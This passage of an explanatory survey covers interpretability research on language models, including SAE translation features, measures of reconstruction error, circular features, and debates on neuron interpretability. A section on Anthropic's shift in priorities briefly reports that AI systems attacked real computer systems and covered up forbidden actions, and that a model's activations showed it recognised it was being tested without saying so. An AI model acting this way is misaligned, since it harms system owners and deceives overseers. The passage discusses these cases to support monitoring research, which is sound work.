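Other properties were harder to control. Editing five neurons changed a word's number in 37% of cases and its gender in 21%. Bau and colleagues suggest that these features are spread across more neurons. The figure for gender may also be low partly because many Spanish nouns have only one gender, so the model can change the gender only by using a different noun. For "The interested parties", it replaced the feminine "partes" with the masculine "partidos".

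### How do large language models start translating?

A large language model has no separate encoder and decoder, and it must first detect from its instructions that the task is translation. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features involved in this step in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

They found 1,004 features that were active on at least 60% of 98 English-Chinese examples. For each feature, they increased its activity and recorded how the SAE's reconstruction of the vector moved. They then ran PCA on these movements and kept 45 features that lined up almost exactly with the first component of their group. An SAE's decoder is linear, so increasing one feature always moves the reconstruction in the same direction, whatever the sentence. The filter therefore selects features with similar directions,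 which doesn't show that they control translation.

The interventions are better evidence. When Wu and colleagues amplified one feature in layer 12, the share of unfaithful Chinese translations, such as empty ones or ones in the wrong language, fell from 19% to 10%. For Arabic, which they hadn't used to find the feature, it fell from 42% to 29%. Translation quality improved less. The Arabic score on COMET, a trained model that rates translations, rose from 40.5 to 42.0. The feature seems to have more effect on whether the model translates at all than on how good its translations are.

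In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with different combinations of source, target and instruction language, some without any English. In Gemma 2, 22 features appeared in all four searches, as did 22 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. But when the researchers doubled each feature or set it to zero, only one feature in each model had a clear effect in the expected direction every time. The 22 features in Gemma 2 did not include either of the two that Wu and colleagues had highlighted, although the studies may have used different SAEs.

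The table shows the effect of each model's best feature on COMET scores. In each pair of numbers, the first is the change after doubling the feature and the second is the change after removing it.

| Translation | Language of instruction | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | English | +4.61 / −5.85 | +1.40 / −3.29 |
| Chinese to Japanese | Chinese | +5.22 / −3.96 | +2.23 / −3.78 |
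| English to Russian | English | +7.46 / −8.93 | +0.87 / −1.64 |
| Arabic to English | Arabic | +1.24 / −1.56 | −0.41 / +0.03 |

Across 23 combinations of languages, doubling the Gemma 2 feature always improved translation and removing it always made translation worse. The same was true for Gemma 3, except when translating Arabic to English with an Arabic instruction. This is good evidence of a translation signal that doesn't depend on the language. The results also show that a feature can be active in every translation prompt without influencing the translation much.

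"Only one" is a bit too strict for Gemma 3, because six other features also had the expected signs in all four of the original settings, with smaller effects. They come from later or nearby layers, so some of them may carry the same signal. Removing another feature, in layer 12, lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, far more than removing the chosen one. Nguyen and colleagues excluded it because doubling it also lowered scores. A model can therefore depend heavily on a feature even when strengthening that feature doesn't raise scores.

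### Is there a shared representation of meaning?

Once a model has started translating, it might connect each pair of languages separately or use a representation of meaning shared by all of them. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the translation goes through a shared representation. They had reason to expect one from *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), which used SAEs to study grammatical concepts across languages. According to Brinton and colleagues, changing the representations of these concepts had predictable effects both within one language and in translation.

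They first tested whether translation quality depends on the particular pair of languages. If *S* is the source language and *T* the target, the simplest model without pairs is

BLEU(S, T) ≈ μ + αₛ + βₜ

where *μ* is the average score, *αₛ* depends only on the source and *βₜ* only on the target. This accounted for 93% of the variance for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 88% for Aya, a multilingual model of the same size. Little is left for pairs to explain. But separate mechanisms for each pair could produce the same pattern if each worked better for languages that are common in the training data.

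In their second test, Brinton and colleagues estimated how much each attention head helped the model prefer a translation paired with the right source sentence over the same translation paired with the wrong one. Many of the most influential heads were the same across 56 translation directions. Disabling the top ten lowered BLEU by about twice as much as disabling random heads in the same layers. Disabling them also made the model worse at general-knowledge questions in a single language, though it had less effect on judgements of grammar. The heads are therefore not specific to translation, but this doesn't establish that they pass on language-neutral meaning.

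In a third, more direct test, Brinton and colleagues gave two models extra training in Xhosa, a language they knew less well. One version of the training used Xhosa sentences paired with English translations, and the other used unpaired text, mostly in Xhosa. The unpaired text raised Llama's BLEU score for Xhosa-to-English translation from 16.8 to 24.8, and the paired text raised it to 24.9. For a smaller Aya model, unpaired text gave 73% of the improvement that paired text did. A model that needed to learn a separate link between Xhosa and English should have gained much more from the pairs. The result mainly concerns how the models read Xhosa, since they already wrote English well.

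To translate a sentence, a model has to choose the output language as well as preserve the meaning. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) found a small, separate set of attention heads for each job in three families of models. Disabling either set disrupted the corresponding job. Adjusting about 1% of the heads made models translate about as well without instructions as with them. SAEs offer another way to separate language from meaning. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) compared 1,000 English sentences with their translations and selected the features whose average activity differed most. The sentences and their translations have the same meaning, so these differences should mostly reflect the language.

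### What a list of features leaves out

Even a complete list of such features wouldn't explain how a model chooses a whole translation. The probability of a translation *y* of a source sentence *x* is a product over its words:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Each word a translation model chooses affects its later choices. If the model writes the feminine noun "partes", the adjective that follows has to be feminine too. An intervention can show that gender matters at one step, but the final sentence depends on many steps.

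Features also interact within a single step. The French verb in the committee example is "a appuyé" in the past singular and "ont appuyé" in the past plural, while the present forms are "appuie" and "appuient". Changing the number changes the auxiliary verb in the past but the verb ending in the present, so the effect of a number feature depends on tense. Testing one feature at a time can't reveal this. Testing all pairs would be a huge task, because the SAEs that Nguyen and colleagues used had about 16,000 features per layer, or more than 130 million pairs.

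Alignment is the least explained of the three things a translation model has to do. Probes and component analysis describe the model's vectors, but which source words the model uses at each step depends on attention weights that change as the translation gets longer. Brinton and colleagues searched for influential heads only at the last position before the translation begins, so their search couldn't show how the model returns to particular source words later.

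Most of these studies also report averages over hundreds of sentences, which are of little use for explaining any single word choice. Bau and colleagues could make a model write "partidos" instead of "partes", but their experiment doesn't explain why the model wrote "partes" to begin with.

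## How much of a language model's representation has been explained?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can reconstruct most of the variance in a language model's vectors, but the part they miss has a large effect on the model's predictions. Nobody has a complete account of what a large language model represents. Anthropic's interpretability team had long worked towards one, but in December 2026 it announced that it was prioritizing safety work with nearer-term uses.

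### Why is next-word prediction harder to explain than sentiment?

A choice among *N* labels depends on at most *N* − 1 numbers, which is very few for a sentiment classifier. GPT-2 Small chooses among 50,257 tokens, so its choice could depend on as many as 50,256 numbers. That is far more than the 768 in its vectors, so counting the labels doesn't help us estimate the number of features.

Training a model to predict words doesn't narrow down which features it might learn, because almost any property of a text helps to predict some word. Suppose a feature is relevant to one token in 10,000, and on those tokens it raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 50%. It saves log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, on each of those tokens, which averages 0.00056 bits per token over the whole text. That is very little, but a thousand such features, each relevant to different tokens, would save more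 than half a bit per token, so a model should learn as many as it has room for.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) note in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that Templeton and colleagues, who trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, could predict whether an SAE would learn a feature for a particular city, animal, food or chemical element from how often that concept occurred. SAEs need larger dictionaries to learn rare features, of which there are a great many.

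### How to measure what is missing

One measure of completeness is the share of variance explained. If *h* is the original vector, *ĥ* its reconstruction and *μ* the mean of all the vectors, the share is

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − μ‖²

where *E* is the average over tokens. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 if every reconstruction is just the mean. For the trained SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' test on Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.85. A high share doesn't guarantee that the important information survives, because some of it may lie in directions with little variance.

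To find out how much the missing part matters, researchers replace the model's vectors with the reconstructions while the model is running and measure how much worse its predictions get. They often report the result as the share of loss recovered:

(L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Here *L* is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE the loss with the reconstructions, and *L₀* the loss when zeros replace the vectors.

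This share can make an SAE look much better than it is. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) points out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because further improvement gets harder as a model gets better. It proposes measuring how much training compute a model would need to reach the damaged model's loss instead.

A made-up example shows how much the two scales can differ. Suppose no model can get its loss below 1.7, and the loss above this floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. A model with a loss of 2.2 is 0.5 above the floor. With a tenth of the compute, it would be 0.5 × 10^0.15 = 0.71 above the floor, for a loss of 2.41. Now suppose an SAE raises the loss from 2.2 to 2.41, and replacing the vectors with zeros raises it to 12.2. The SAE has recovered 98% of the loss, but the model's loss is now the same as if it had been trained with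 a tenth of the compute.

Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in 2024 that GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE inserted performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Tracing a whole computation would require SAEs at many layers, which could reduce performance further.

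In replies to Bushnaq, Leo Gao agreed that comparison with zeros gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, added that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute. The compute estimates are therefore rough. Nanda usually reports the plain change in loss, which avoids both problems but is harder to compare between models.

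Neither measure shows whether anyone can interpret the features, since the full set of principal components scores perfectly on both.

### Why probes have no comparable measure

A probe's accuracy is the share of labels it predicts correctly for one feature, which doesn't measure how much of the representation has been explained. Pimentel and colleagues estimated that part of speech has an entropy of about 3.6 bits per word in English. Identifying one of GPT-2's tokens can take up to 15.6 bits, and a contextual representation also contains information about the rest of the text. Even a perfect part-of-speech probe would therefore leave most of the information in the vector unexplained.

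Adding up the results of many probes doesn't show how much of a representation has been explained, because linguistic features overlap. A word with a tense is a verb, so a total for tense and part of speech would count some of the same information twice. Shen and colleagues' reversed probe comes closer because it can measure how much of the vector a list of features accounts for, but it needs labels for every feature on the list.

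### What do sparse autoencoders miss?

Engels and colleagues call the variance that SAEs leave unexplained "dark matter". Small dictionaries may account for only part of it. When Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some error would remain however large the dictionary became.

To study this error, Engels and colleagues tried to predict it from the original vector. If a dictionary lacks a feature with direction *f*, where *f* has length 1, the reconstruction leaves out

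(f·h)f

This is a linear function of *h*, so a matrix can calculate it exactly. Error that a linear map can predict is therefore a sign that the SAE has missed features, or at least failed to learn whole directions.

Linear maps fitted to 150,000 vectors from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 97,000 other vectors, depending on the SAE. Some of this error arises because reconstructions tend to be too short, by about 10% in the Gemma SAEs, and a linear map could correct that without finding any missing features. If the maps did only this, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the original vector, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5, so the maps also predicted error that wasn't due to length.

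The size of the error was even easier to predict than its direction. A linear function of the activation vector explained 70% to 95% of the variation in size from token to token, and large SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as small ones. Because the errors follow a pattern, it is worth studying what SAEs fail to reconstruct.

In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely, larger dictionaries reduced the linearly predictable error. The remaining error, which they call non-linear error, stayed about the same when the number of active features per token was fixed. In other layers, it fell a little. If the trend in the middle layers continues, larger dictionaries will not remove the non-linear error.

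Engels and colleagues then took one SAE whose error was about half linear and half non-linear, and trained a new SAE on each half. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on non-linear error left 59%. Features from the non-linear half also had description scores about 5 percentage points lower. These gaps support the idea that the non-linear error contains fewer undiscovered features, but they are small. Both kinds of error harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

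Two attempts to reduce the non-linear error had limited success. A slower search for the best combination of features from the same dictionary cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the non-linear part. The outputs of SAEs at earlier points in the network predicted 4% to 14% of the non-linear error.

Allowing more active features per token shrank the non-linear error. Some of that error may therefore come from the limit the analyst sets on active features rather than from anything non-linear in the model.

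### Features that are not single directions

SAEs assume that every feature is a single direction, but some features need more than one. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Liao and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. For weekdays, an idealised version puts day *k* at the point

(cos(360°k/7), sin(360°k/7))

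If the days of the week are arranged in a circle, counting forward is a rotation. Moving two days ahead is always a turn of about 103 degrees, whether from Monday to Wednesday or from Saturday to Monday. Engels, Liao and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems that involved counting forward and changed the day's position on the circle in the models' internal representations. The effects on the answers indicated that the models were using the circle to solve the problems.

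Each of the methods in the earlier sections would capture part of this arrangement:

- **Linear probes.** A probe trained to name the day would be right every time, because a straight line can separate each point on the circle from the other six. Its success would reveal nothing about the circle. If the labels were numbers from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, a linear probe could explain only 66% of their variance, because Sunday is next to Monday.
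- **Principal and independent components.** Neither PCA nor ICA can choose between axes here, because the variance and the excess kurtosis are the same in every direction. The circle appears only when someone plots both axes together.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** A dictionary can have one feature for each day and rebuild all seven points exactly. The order of the days then survives only in the angles between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

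An analyst who reads an SAE dictionary one feature at a time would find features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" but miss the circle that represents the days of the week. Engels, Liao and colleagues found such circles by examining groups of related SAE features together.

Circles are a mild exception to the idea that features are directions, because each one still lies in a plane, but other arrangements are more complicated. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) studied how a Claude model predicts line breaks. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve, and many SAE features each cover a short stretch of that curve. A list of these features would describe a single quantity as dozens of separate facts.

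The most serious exception comes from small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of tokens. These networks marked a token's position in the sequence more by the size of a vector than by its direction. Tokens at different positions share the same directions, so no projection can remove one position without disturbing the others. The tasks were artificial, and the result doesn't establish that large language models store anything in the same way.

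### How representations change during training

All the figures so far describe fully trained models. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Language Models with SVCCA* (2019), Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez followed a recurrent language model during training.

Comparing vectors from different stages of training, or from different networks, is difficult because their coordinates don't correspond. Canonical correlation analysis gets around this. Researchers run the same text through both networks and put the vectors in two matrices, *X* and *Y*, with one row per token. They then look for a direction in each space such that the tokens' scores on the two directions correlate as strongly as possible:

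ρ₁ = max over u, v of corr(Xu, Yv)

The next pair of directions has the highest correlation among those uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The average of these correlations measures how similar the two sets of vectors are. Replacing *X* with *XR*, for any invertible matrix *R*, doesn't change the result, because *XR* has the same scores along *R*⁻¹*u* as *X* has along *u*. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of axes that makes single coordinates hard to interpret.

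Saphra and Lopez compared a language model with networks trained to label parts of speech, word meanings or topics. The language model's representations came to resemble those of the part-of-speech tagger early in training, and those of the topic classifier later. The language model's recurrent layers grew more similar to the tagger's as training went on, while its embedding layer grew less similar.

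The order makes sense, since part of speech helps to predict almost every word and depends mostly on nearby text, whereas topic depends on a longer stretch. But the method may favour some features over others, because it uses principal components to discard low-variance directions before calculating any correlations. Lampinen and colleagues found that hard or rare features tend to have low variance, so the method could miss them or detect them late.

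More recent research follows individual features through training. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), fitted one sparse dictionary to checkpoints from several stages of an open language model's training to see when linguistic features emerged, persisted or disappeared. Cammarata, at the AI company Goodfire, tracked single neurons during training in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things, because the finished vectors don't show the history that connects them.

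### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Even a perfect list of features would not explain how a model computes with them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the ambitious hope of reading a network like a computer program. A program's parts are connected explicitly, but the connection between two features in a network depends partly on the angle between their directions. When there are more features than dimensions, some of those angles are accidental. For the three topics whose directions are 120 degrees apart, every pair has a dot product of −0.5, although the topics are unrelated. Turner and colleagues call connections that don't help the model "interference weights". They studied these weights in a one-layer transformer because researchers had not yet been able to identify specific ones in any trained transformer.

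Explanations of single answers are also incomplete. In March 2025, researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread traced how active features influenced one another to produce a particular output. The tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that Anthropic's team had turned from fully explaining networks towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Most of the other reasons are about urgency:

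- Developers currently catch many problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. This may work less well as models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that were not allowed. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did, and its internal vectors can provide evidence.
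- Developers need to anticipate how training will affect a model's behaviour.

The team still does basic research, but it now studies models at several levels of abstraction instead of relying on breaking them into small parts.

One of the newer tools translates vectors directly into text, which Lindsey considers more tractable than a full account. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Like an SAE, this system learns by reconstruction, but it uses a short text instead of a list of active features, so it can describe things that nobody has listed. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the system helped reveal cases in which the model's vectors indicated that the model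 was being tested, although it had not written this.

The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied. However, training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the vector, whether or not it is true. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the tools aren't reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

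Google DeepMind had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which members of its interpretability team published in December 2025, describes a move over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. Neither decision shows that a full explanation of a model's representations is impossible, because a team that needs results within 18 months will also pass over research whose uses nobody can predict yet.

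### The case for fuller accounts

Cammarata argues that the outlook for complete explanations is much better than most researchers believed, because a network's own neurons are already meaningful. These neurons are the units inside a transformer's layers, not the coordinates of the vectors that pass between layers. A non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so the argument that coordinates are arbitrary doesn't apply to them. If Cammarata is right, researchers don't need PCA, ICA or SAEs to find meaningful axes.

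In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative values count separately) have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Better tools and newer models may explain some of the difference but, as Cammarata acknowledges, the estimates also depend on the threshold below which the researcher ignores activations and on what counts as one job.

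Two technical studies from November 2026 support parts of this case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as the text that activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. The output of one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is easy to describe even though its inputs have little in common. It promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

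*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) tested whether written descriptions of neurons can predict their behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or "experts". Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted values simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable. Unlike reconstruction scores, this test measures how well a description in words can stand in for part of the network, but it covers only strong activations.

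Tigges and colleagues justify this focus by showing that the model's loss rose by just 2.9% when they kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts. But on the made-up curve used earlier, a 2.9% rise from a loss of 2.2 would be equivalent to training with less than half the compute, so even this small increase may reflect the loss of a good deal of what the model has learned.

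In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In every family of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
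| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The reply also found that the 7.8% figure leaves out an expert that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues did not alter. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

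These counts are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But they suggest that describing each neuron is only part of the work. An account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processes one token would involve 286,000 descriptions, and researchers would still have to explain how the neurons work together.
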